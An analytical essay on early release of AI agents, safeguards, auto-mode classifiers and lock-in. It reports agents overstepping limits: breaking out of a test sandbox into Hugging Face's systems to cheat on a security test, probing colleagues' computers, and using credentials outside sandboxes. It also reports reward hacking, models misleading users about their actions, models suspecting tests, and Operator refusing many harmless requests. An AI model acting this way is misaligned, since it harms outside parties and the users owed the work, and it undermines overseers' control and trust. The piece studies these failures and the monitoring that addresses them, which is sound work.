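OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which its models had been bad at. It also built a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, and it made sessions easier for users to inspect. Then it replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computers.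 OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. The episode does support two premises of the early-release argument. Using the model revealed failures that tests had missed, and the company acted on what it learned, even though this interrupted its own work.

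But the people using the model were OpenAI's employees. By its own account, OpenAI found the problems because access was limited and monitored, so the episode supports staged use much more than public release. With a million customers, OpenAI would have had far more activity to monitor and would have found it harder to pause.

The episode also counts against the premise that lessons from weak agents carry over to strong ones. OpenAI explained that earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, while this one kept looking for a way around it. Experience with the first Operator could not have revealed this behavior, because the first Operator didn't have it. OpenAI's general practice of starting small, watching and pausing did carry over, but the company did not need a public product to learn it.

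The repair may have been incomplete. OpenAI gave no rates for the replay, and noted that a model does not always repeat its behaviour when someone replays a situation. Commenting on a later OpenAI model in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying cause. He said companies need evidence of improvement beyond those tests.

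### The Hugging Face incident

The day after OpenAI published that account, it disclosed a much worse failure. Its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had reported the break-in on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). The agents were trying to do well on a security test and believed that Hugging Face had the answers.

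The agents were being tested, and no customer was involved. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said that the main model, and others still in training, were not meant for public release. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or to communicate with each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and 700 took part in the attack. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, OpenAI's first announcement also named GPT-5.6 Sol, so a released model may also have been involved.

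Operator had been public for almost 18 months by then, and Anthropic's first computer-using agent for 21. If releasing weak agents prepares a company for strong ones, it should have helped here.

Critics can say that early release plainly did not prepare OpenAI for its own agents becoming intruders. OpenAI had learned from its public agents about careless users, malicious websites and fraud. It admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The agents had overloaded an internal service until it failed, and security staff investigated and locked it down without realising how much was going on. OpenAI also found that the model had succeeded by cheating in earlier training, which made it more likely to cheat again. OODA Loop's *What Happened* blames that training, which no customer could have seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of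 HuggingFace*, complained that the industry deals with its problems "with afterthought, rather than forethought".

Supporters can reply that the incident happened in the kind of closed testing that critics prefer. OpenAI had already shown, with its long-running model, how to limit access, watch whole sequences of actions and pause when something went wrong. If it had watched its tests as closely as its employees' sessions, it might well have stopped the agents sooner. On this reading, the method was sound, and OpenAI's mistake was to apply it only to deployment. The incident also prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations.

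The critics seem to have the better case on whether public agents had prepared OpenAI. The supporters' reply shows that limited, monitored use is valuable, but OpenAI did not need customers in order to monitor its own tests. But the incident also counts against the simple alternative of building strong agents and keeping them inside the company, because OpenAI did that and the agents still harmed an outside company.

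Incidents in security tests also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from evaluations and its own staff's use, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact.

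### What the alternatives can and cannot reveal

A company that wants to learn about an agent without releasing it to everyone has several options, and each misses something different.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid red teams | New attacks, and whether defences stop them | How often attacks happen, and how ordinary people behave |
| Simulated websites | Whether a new version makes more mistakes than the old one | Situations that the designers did not imagine |
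| Monitored internal use | Failures during long, real tasks | Use by people who know little about AI |
| Closed pilots | Ordinary requests, and how habits change over months | Rare failures, and serious attackers |
| Trusted testers | What experts can do with a strong model | Careless or malicious use |
| Public release | Rare failures, real attackers and independent scrutiny | Anything the company fails to notice |

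In Anthropic's experience, human red teams are better than machines at inventing attacks. OpenAI's testers for Operator came from 20 countries and spoke two dozen languages, which is more variety than a small pilot would offer. But they had to avoid causing real harm, so they could not test how a bank or a courier would cope with such harm.

Anthropic uses trusted testers for its strongest models. It gives vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos, a version with fewer restrictions on security and biology work, and sells the more restricted Fable to everyone. Mozilla used successive versions through 2026 to find bugs in the Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic could learn a lot from a customer like Mozilla about what a strong model can do, but less about how criminals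 would use one, because the vetting is partly meant to keep criminals out.

Google's simulation is probably the most elaborate. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private copy of the web, with thousands of synthetic sites, where Google tests the agent in its Chrome browser. When the agent goes to a familiar address, a program secretly redirects it to an imitation. Google considered testing on the live web ineffective, because sites keep changing, and irresponsible, because an unrestrained agent could do harm. The imitation sites let engineers repeat a test exactly, which is impossible in real use.

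Google disguised the addresses because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently. Stronger models make this problem worse. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic said this made their real behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic's tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes are harder to interpret as a result. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of that fall could come from a model guessing that it was being tested. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and scored almost as low, at 3.3%. A separate Anthropic test showed a similar fall across models, but Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras*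 (2026) cautioned that the test's rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in everyday use.

What public release adds to a closed pilot is mostly scale, and a simple calculation shows how much that is worth. If a failure happens with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tasks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A modest pilot would find an agent's common failures, so the extra lessons from a wide release concern rare ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 pilot users each set ten tasks a week for three months, or about 130,000 tasks in all. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would appear about 13 times. One that happens once in a million would have only a 12% chance of appearing, while a public agent doing a million tasks a day would produce it about once a day.

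Rare failures can be the worst, as PocketOS discovered, so the lessons from them may be valuable. But the company has to notice these failures among a million tasks a day, and by then they have already happened to someone. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, also told the Science Media Centre that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how a group will behave, and that the group's size can change the outcome. A pilot with 1,000 users might miss such an effect, though so might a public release in which the agents rarely interact.

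A weak model that seldom suspects a test will behave much the same in a simulation as in real use, so its maker can learn a lot about it in private. Stronger models are better at recognising tests, so real use becomes harder to replace as models improve, which is also when their mistakes do the most harm. A company therefore has the least need of the public to find mistakes at the beginning, though supporters of early release are right that mistakes do less harm then.

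## Have the restrictions imposed at launch been kept?

OpenAI and Anthropic relied partly on their first agents being weak, but they also restricted what the agents could do or told customers how to restrict them. A company that learns from a release has reason to relax some restrictions and tighten others, so dropping one is not a bad sign in itself. It matters more whether the company replaced it with something as good, and whether it had evidence for the change at the time.

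### What the companies restricted

Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's computers, so it could not reach the files on the user's machine. When it encountered a login or payment form, it asked the user to take over and took no screenshots while the user typed. It was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as sending an email. OpenAI explained at the launch that Operator also declined bank transactions and decisions such as whom to hire. On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, it ran in "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

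OpenAI enforced the ban on banking tasks by training Operator to refuse them, so some could still get through. In a test on artificial examples, Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks. OpenAI described these refusals as a decision for "this early stage" and had tuned the agent to be especially cautious. In one of its tests, Operator refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. Users had good reason to want some of these restrictions relaxed, and OpenAI had hinted that it would relax them.

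Anthropic restricted much less in October 2024. It advised developers to take precautions, chiefly isolating the agent and keeping it away from account logins, but did not require them. Anthropic could not break this advice to developers, but it could sell products that went against it.

### What became of the restrictions

The table compares each product with its maker's first agent. "Replaced" means that another safeguard now does roughly the same job, and "added" means that the first agent had no such restriction.

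| Product | Separate computer | Passwords | Approval of actions | Trading and bank transfers | User must be watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Claude on the user's desktop, March 2026 | Dropped | Loosened: works in apps where the user has signed in | Added: asks before using each new app | Added: blocks trading apps, and training discourages transfers | Never required |
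| OpenAI's dots, September 2026 | Loosened: cloud computer, but users can connect their own | Replaced: saved passwords that the model cannot see | Loosened: users set the rules, with some fixed exceptions | Not reported | Apparently dropped |
| Anthropic's Duet, October 2026 | Kept: cloud computer | Replaced: a form that hides passwords from the model | Added: approval for payments and deletions | Added: banned even if the user approves | Never required |
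| Gemini on the Mac, November 2026 | None: uses the owner's Mac | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI changed Operator's restrictions little in the first six months. When it gave Operator a newer model in May 2025, it kept the approvals, refusals and watch mode. OpenAI reported that in its test, the new version asked for approval 94% of the times it should have, up from 92%, and before every financial transaction.

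ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator that July, kept the original restrictions but could do much more. It had a terminal for running commands and could read connected accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI offered it to Plus and Team subscribers straight away and to large organisations in August. In a statement quoted by Process Excellence Network, OpenAI said the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" even with its added safeguards. OpenAI had rated Operator low for biological and chemical risk six months earlier, but it treated this agent as High as a precaution.

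Two of the new restrictions were that the agent could not use ChatGPT's memory and that its terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says of both, and of watch mode, "We may revisit this in the future". For watch mode, OpenAI said this would depend partly on what it learned from deployment, but it did not specify what it would have to learn.

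The same report shows that a company can keep a ban but enforce it less reliably. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time. OpenAI reported 92% for the original Operator, slightly below its first estimate, and 98% for the May version. A request that ChatGPT agent failed to refuse would probably still have needed the user's approval, since the agent asked before every financial transaction in the test.

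### From a remote browser to the user's desktop

In March 2026 Anthropic let Claude operate a subscriber's own computer without a sandbox, nearly the opposite of what it had advised developers to do in 2024. Users could also assign tasks by phone for Claude to do "while you're away", according to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026).

Anthropic did add safeguards. Claude must ask before it uses each new app, users can list apps that Claude may never open, and a program checks the model's internal activity for signs of prompt injection.

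The announcement included no figures for how well these safeguards worked. The month before, Anthropic had published the test in which persistent attackers got past Opus 4.6's safeguards more than half the time. Anthropic released the feature early, again to learn from use.

OpenAI has since made a similar change. ChatGPT can now operate desktop apps and fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac in November. The Tech Portal's report on the launch did not describe Gemini's restrictions.

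Dots and Duet partly go against the trend, because by default both work on computers in the cloud, as Operator did. This protects the files on the user's laptop but does much less to protect their accounts. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, and an agent connected to somebody's inbox can email the wrong person whichever computer it runs on.

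Password handling is a better example of one safeguard replacing another. Operator had to recognise a login form and hand control to the user, so the protection depended partly on the model. Duet's users type their password into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it directly to the cloud browser. Dots sign in with saved passwords that the model never sees. Both designs probably protect better against a hijacked model that tries to steal a password.

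Takeover also meant that the user was present when Operator gained access to an account. An agent with a saved password can sign in while the user is away. ChatGPT's Wallet similarly saves a card and asks the user to approve each purchase, so the user no longer has to enter the card details each time.

Watch mode is poorly suited to an agent meant to work all day. Neither The Indian Express nor Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* mentions it among the safeguards for dots. Dots with no assigned task can read connected apps to look for useful things to do, but OpenAI does not let them send messages, change anything or control a browser. These limits protect users between tasks, but not during the riskiest parts of a task, when watch mode protected them.

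OpenAI has also handed some decisions to users. Depending on the account and the app, they can choose settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says carries elevated risk. OpenAI leaves the riskiest option out of the standard account-wide setting. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that the industry has not yet fully addressed some of the risks, especially prompt injection, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept them.

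### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because they used to ask constantly. By default, Claude Code asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, while an earlier account put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves much alone, because if one command in 100 were dangerous, a user who read every request and never made a mistake would still approve 99% of them. Anthropic accepted that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. It also found that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so people do reject some kinds of request.

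By June 2026 about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had already written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these people had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without automated review, these users' commands would often have run with no review.

Auto mode leaves approval to a classifier, a separate program that reviews actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

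Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Users can switch back, and those who had already set a different default kept it. In the August announcement, Anthropic did not repeat the advice about isolation, but it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

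### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that the change made users safer was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to do a coding task in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

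The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them objected, which makes it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

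Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after seeing at least 50 requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier let through 116 commands, while the testers let through 910. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, so they may attempt more dangerous actions. On these figures, they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before users were worse off.

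If Operator asked for approval before 92% of its mistakes and its users also caught only 13.6% of those, approvals would cut the risk by about 13%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 90%. The true figure is probably higher than 13%, because an email to the wrong person is easier to spot than a dangerous command, and Operator asked for approval much less often than Claude Code did.

### What the study cannot show

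Anthropic commissioned the study and published the results in the post announcing the new default. It had a commercial interest in defending that default. The vendor's involvement helps but does not make the study independent.

The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a company's live database. They also knew less about the systems they were working on. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect is larger, though the testers' detection rate was 13.6%, so real users could do much better and still do worse than the classifier.

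The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Real use suggests that the classifier is more selective than that. At Gusto, a payroll software company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action.

The average also doesn't show how careful users fared. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what Anthropic staff had authorised. It accepted that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The later study does not refute this, because it did not report results for the most careful testers separately. Careful users can switch back, but they may not realise that they should.

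More importantly, the study compared automated review with badly designed human review, in which testers saw dozens of routine requests and then one that mattered. If a classifier approved the routine requests and passed only the suspicious ones to a person, that person might do much better. Auto mode does some of this when Claude asks the user about a blocked action. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking people to approve every action, but weaker evidence about how much they could contribute if agents asked them less often.

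Anthropic offered other evidence, which is harder to interpret. It looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But Anthropic did not report how often each kind of session was flagged. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, there would be 63 harmful sessions in every 100,000 with manual approval and 72 with auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions.

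Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks switched off. The potential benefit of automated review is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's automated reviewer checked its actions.

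Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, some of which it never showed to Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of failures in ordinary use. But the test measures the improvement more fairly than it would have if Anthropic had seen every attack.

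### Restrictions that remain, and new ones

Both companies still limit what their agents can do with money. Duet won't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*. It also refuses to enter someone else's account. Users must approve each payment and each new account it creates. An automated check, separate from the model that does the work, compares every action with what the user intended.

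This is stricter than anything Anthropic imposed on developers in 2024. A ban that the user cannot waive doesn't depend on the user's attention, so approval fatigue can't weaken it. Anthropic acknowledged that too many requests teach people to "tap through them" and said it would keep adjusting how often Duet asks. It has also barred the classifier in Claude Code from approving the sending of secrets or private code to outsiders. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

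In May 2026 OpenAI let American users connect their bank accounts, credit cards and investments to ChatGPT for budgeting advice, but it has not announced letting ChatGPT move their money. The feature supported more than 12,000 institutions, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026). OpenAI said that ChatGPT could not see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT can now connect to your bank account*. OpenAI also said that dots need the user's explicit consent to change passwords or permanently delete data, and that users must confirm payments. The coverage of the launch does not say whether dots will make a bank transfer.

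The bans on trading and transfers are reassuring, but they may be the easiest restrictions to keep. Several large banks already block outside agents, so a company that lifted its ban would gain little at first. It would also risk a costly mistake.

Apple has made it harder to give agents control of a Mac. In a test version of macOS 27.3, turning on ChatGPT's computer use takes 14 steps, up from four, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Tech Portal. Apple has added warnings that prompt users to reconsider and has split the relevant permission in two, separating apps that control other apps from accessibility tools. Apple told developers in October that it wanted people to grant such access only through "very explicit user action".

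Apple is developing its own agent, which gives it a reason to slow down competing ones, and it already faces a Justice Department lawsuit partly about blocking other companies' access to its features. The 14 setup steps may also offer limited protection, because users go through them only once, before the agent has done anything, and somebody determined to use the agent will probably click through them all. Still, the steps make it unlikely that anyone will give an agent control of their computer by accident.

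### Did the evidence come before the changes?

Defenders of the companies can describe these changes as early release working properly. Anthropic released Claude Code with constant requests for approval and found through use that people stopped reading them. It built a replacement, offered it as an option, had outsiders attack it, and only then made it the default. It moved more slowly with large organisations: in August it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to warn their administrators before making the change. The figures on how people write their own rules and switch off checks could hardly have been gathered without real use, though the experiment with testers did not need a release.

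Critics can answer that nearly every change also made the product easier to sell. Anthropic advertised that customers on its Team and Enterprise plans who used auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code), and that agents could now run for hours. OpenAI launched dots weeks after Meta's Muse had drawn millions of downloads. A company under commercial pressure may relax a restriction first and then look for evidence that it was unnecessary. Anthropic's studies could still be right, but it would have tended to study the restrictions that customers disliked.

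AI companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI shelved a stronger version of GPT-6 Astra because the model was too willing to mislead users about its actions. But the decision applied only to that model, and OpenAI still launched dots, an always-on agent built on the existing one.

The defenders' account fits approvals in Claude Code fairly well, and also password handling, where the new designs appear better. The critics' account fits isolation and watch mode better. Anthropic put Claude on users' own desktops soon after publishing poor results against persistent attackers, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained what it learned that made watch mode unnecessary.

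Anthropic's latest extension of auto mode falls somewhere between the two. In October the company said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, and noted that the data in its August post were specifically for Claude Code. The comparison between user and classifier could come out differently in the other apps, because people who cannot judge a shell command may be good at noticing that an email is about to go to the wrong person.

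## Does early release make agent autonomy hard to reverse?

Anthropic took about 20 weeks to turn auto mode from an optional preview into Claude Code's default. Each step was modest, and Anthropic had some evidence to support the last one. Critics of early release worry about where a long series of such steps leads.

Critics of early release argue that each step toward autonomy makes the next look ordinary. People let an agent do something harmless, it mostly works, and they stop checking, so a slightly bigger task no longer seems to need a decision. Meanwhile, engineers write standards that assume agents run unwatched. By the time an agent can do serious damage, people no longer consider whether it should act alone, because they accepted that years earlier for a much weaker one. Going back would then mean rewriting software and persuading millions of people to read approval requests again.

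Wide dependence on a technology is not necessarily a problem. Almost every office depends on email, and few people want to undo that. For dependence on agents to count against early release, critics have to show that it will continue after evidence of harm appears, and that early release makes this worse than later release would. They have decent theoretical support for the first claim. The second is much harder to show, because nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had waited.

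### Why both sides can cite Collingridge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, he continued, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

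Supporters of early release can argue that if nobody can foresee how agents will affect the world, companies should put them into use while few people depend on them, and find out sooner. Critics answer that people will come to depend on agents through that same use. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the loss of control to "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" and want it to continue.

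Knowledge and dependence need not grow at the same rate, though. Dependence grows with the number of customers and the money they spend, while knowledge grows mostly with the number of users somebody is watching closely. A limited trial can therefore provide much of the knowledge early while creating little dependence.

Agents also fit Collingridge's dilemma imperfectly, because they change every few months. A company may come to understand the faults of last year's agent just as its customers come to rely on this year's. Early release then makes customers dependent sooner, and their dependence carries over from one agent to the next, but it brings forward only some of the knowledge about agents' faults.

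Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer options that they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep looking for signs of mistakes. His advice doesn't require a company to hold agents back. It would favour short contracts, a backup way to do the work, and customers who have practised switching the agent off.

### Keyboards, adopters and booster rockets

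Economists use the term path dependence when an early choice, perhaps an arbitrary one, shapes what people do long afterwards. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard its best-known example in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because employers owned QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Hardly anyone switched to a rival layout designed by August Dvorak, although in US Navy experiments that David cited, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

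Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They pointed out that Dvorak had probably been involved in the Navy's experiments, and that a 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining. If they were right, people kept QWERTY because it was good enough. Likewise, people's continued use of agents would not be evidence that they are stuck with them.

Brian Arthur, an economist, gave a more exact account in 1989. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and some prefer B, but every adopter also gains from picking what earlier adopters picked. Suppose someone who prefers B values it at $b$ and values A at a lower amount $a$, and gains $s$ for each earlier adopter of whichever technology they choose. That person will choose A anyway if

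$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers who have already adopted each one. After A's lead passes this point, everybody chooses A and the lead can only grow. Arthur showed that one technology always wins eventually, but the order in which people arrive decides which.

In the case of agents, a cautious firm might be choosing between a standard with strict permission checks, worth 50 units to it, and a looser one worth 30. Each firm already using a standard adds 0.1 units to its value, because wider use brings more ready-made connections. The cautious firm will choose the looser standard once it has over 200 more users than the strict one. If the lead is 2,000 users, the strict standard's own features have to be worth over 200 units more than the looser one's for the firm to choose it, ten times the original gap of 20. The numbers are invented, but they show why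 a firm that cares about safety might still pick the less safe option. Arthur's basic model leaves out that the winner can improve after it has won, which turned out to be important for agents.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers came to accept a growing risk from the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, judged the remaining margin acceptable and flew again. They then compared the next case of damage with what they had already accepted, instead of with the original design. On 28 January 1986 one of Challenger's joints failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and stressed that the engineers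 and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules.

Before that flight the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a chance of disaster as high as about 12% per flight.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025) recommended his essay and connected it to his own worry that nobody would take prompt injection seriously unless it caused a spectacular loss. In one way the drift is harder to notice with agents than with rockets. NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals after each flight, but a user whose agent nearly obeyed a malicious web page will usually see only a finished task. But agents fail often and publicly in small ways, so their users have more warnings than NASA's managers did.

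Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This comparison is sensible if people really do click through prompts, but Anthropic had designed approvals on the assumption that users would read them. The new standard for safety was what users did after they had stopped reading. Vaughan's engineers changed their standard in much the same way, by comparing each launch with the last one. But Anthropic's replacement for approvals caught many more dangerous commands than the testers did, whereas NASA did not replace the joint.

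### The protocol that connects agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best case for studying technical lock-in, because it is public and has a dated history. Five weeks after launching computer use, Anthropic published *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), which complained that every new data source needed its own custom connection to an AI system. If ten AI applications each have to work with 100 services, developers may have to write 1,000 connectors. With a common standard they need about 110, one for each application and one for each service.

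An MCP server is a program that gives AI applications access to a service, such as a company's file store, and lists the tools it offers, such as file search. The AI application gives this list to the model and passes the model's requests to the server. At launch, Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and the payments company Block was an early adopter.

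Under Arthur's model, an open standard like this will be hard to dislodge once it is ahead, so its early gaps matter. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) described authentication (checking who is asking) and authorization (checking what they may do) as "not currently part of the core", though developers could agree on their own arrangements. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) required applications to get the user's explicit consent before using any tool, but conceded that the protocol could not enforce this.

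The gap was less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic's customers began with servers running on their own computers, and Anthropic had not yet released its toolkits for remote servers. The designers also knew about the gap, since they invited developers to help fill it.

They did so four months later, in the March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which included an authorization framework built on OAuth, the system that lets you give one app access to your account on another. The framework was optional, and remained so in the June version. It also covered only connections over the web. Servers on the user's own machine were supposed to get their login details from the machine's settings, so an agent using them has whatever access the stored keys allow. PocketOS lost its database through a stored key with no restrictions, and a better system for web logins would not have prevented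 that.

MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year, and called MCP the industry standard. Automated systems download software repeatedly, so these figures are far larger than the number of people or firms involved. The figures also don't measure how many servers check who is calling. Authorization was optional, so a developer could follow the rules and run a server without it. The best measure of what the first version left behind would be a scan of working servers, counting how many require a login and how many rely on keys that never expire.

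### What the maintainers could change, and how long it took

In July 2026 the maintainers published the largest revision since the launch. Until then, a remote server had usually kept a continuing session with each client. The maintainers removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) described this as a change that needed a "clean break". Advertising technology firms had to rework servers they had already built, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026).

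The maintainers also tightened some rules. A server may now ask the user for something only while handling a request from the user or agent, which the maintainers had previously only recommended. The new way of asking works without a permanent connection, so more services can use it. An executive at the database company Supabase said its tools would now be able to confirm with the user before running a query that deletes data.

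So even a very widely used standard can change in ways that break existing software. But developers wanted sessions removed, because sessions made large systems expensive to run. Imposing a change that developers would rather avoid, and that mostly protects other people, would be a harder test.

The authorization changes come closer to that, and the old software slowed them down. One client often connects to many servers with different login services, so an attacker can confuse the client about which service has replied. The remedy is for each login service to include its identity in the reply. Clients must now check this identity, but they do not yet have to reject replies that leave it out. The maintainers expect to require clients to reject such replies in a future version, and asked login services to start including the identity now. The Agentic AI Foundation claimed that the July revision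 closes off this whole class of attack. That seems premature, since clients cannot check the identity when a login service leaves it out.

Old features take a long time to disappear as well:

| Feature | Replacement available | Formally deprecated | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method for connecting over the web | March 2025 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Original method for clients to register themselves | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
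| Letting a server request text from the user's model | Direct use of AI companies' services | July 2026 | July 2027 |

The original connection method will therefore have lasted at least 28 months after its replacement arrived. Some of the delay is deliberate. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, there was previously no formal policy on removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning. Developers now get at least twelve months' notice, which businesses like, but a feature that turns out to be a bad idea will normally last at least another year.

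Anthropic no longer controls the Model Context Protocol (MCP) alone. MCPowered's *Anthropic MCP* reports that the company donated it in December 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software, which formed the Agentic AI Foundation with further contributions from Block and OpenAI. This makes it less likely that one company will change the standard to suit itself. But nobody can switch off MCP the way OpenAI could switch off Operator on its own servers, because anyone can keep running an old version.

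MCP is mainly evidence about how hard it is to stop using connected agents. The protocol makes it easy for an agent to reach a company's files, but the application running the agent determines whether a person approves each step. Critics who say that autonomy is hard to reverse need evidence about how people and firms use agents.

### What it would cost to pause

The annualised revenue of Claude Code, meaning its current revenue projected over a year, passed $2.5 billion by early April 2026, up from $1 billion in early January. Switching it off for a month would have cost Anthropic about $83 million in sales at the January rate and about $208 million at the April rate. Savings on computing would offset part of that loss, but some customers would not come back, which would add to it. A company with more to lose also has more reason to avoid a disaster. But as revenue grows each quarter, it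 will take a stronger case to persuade the company to pause.

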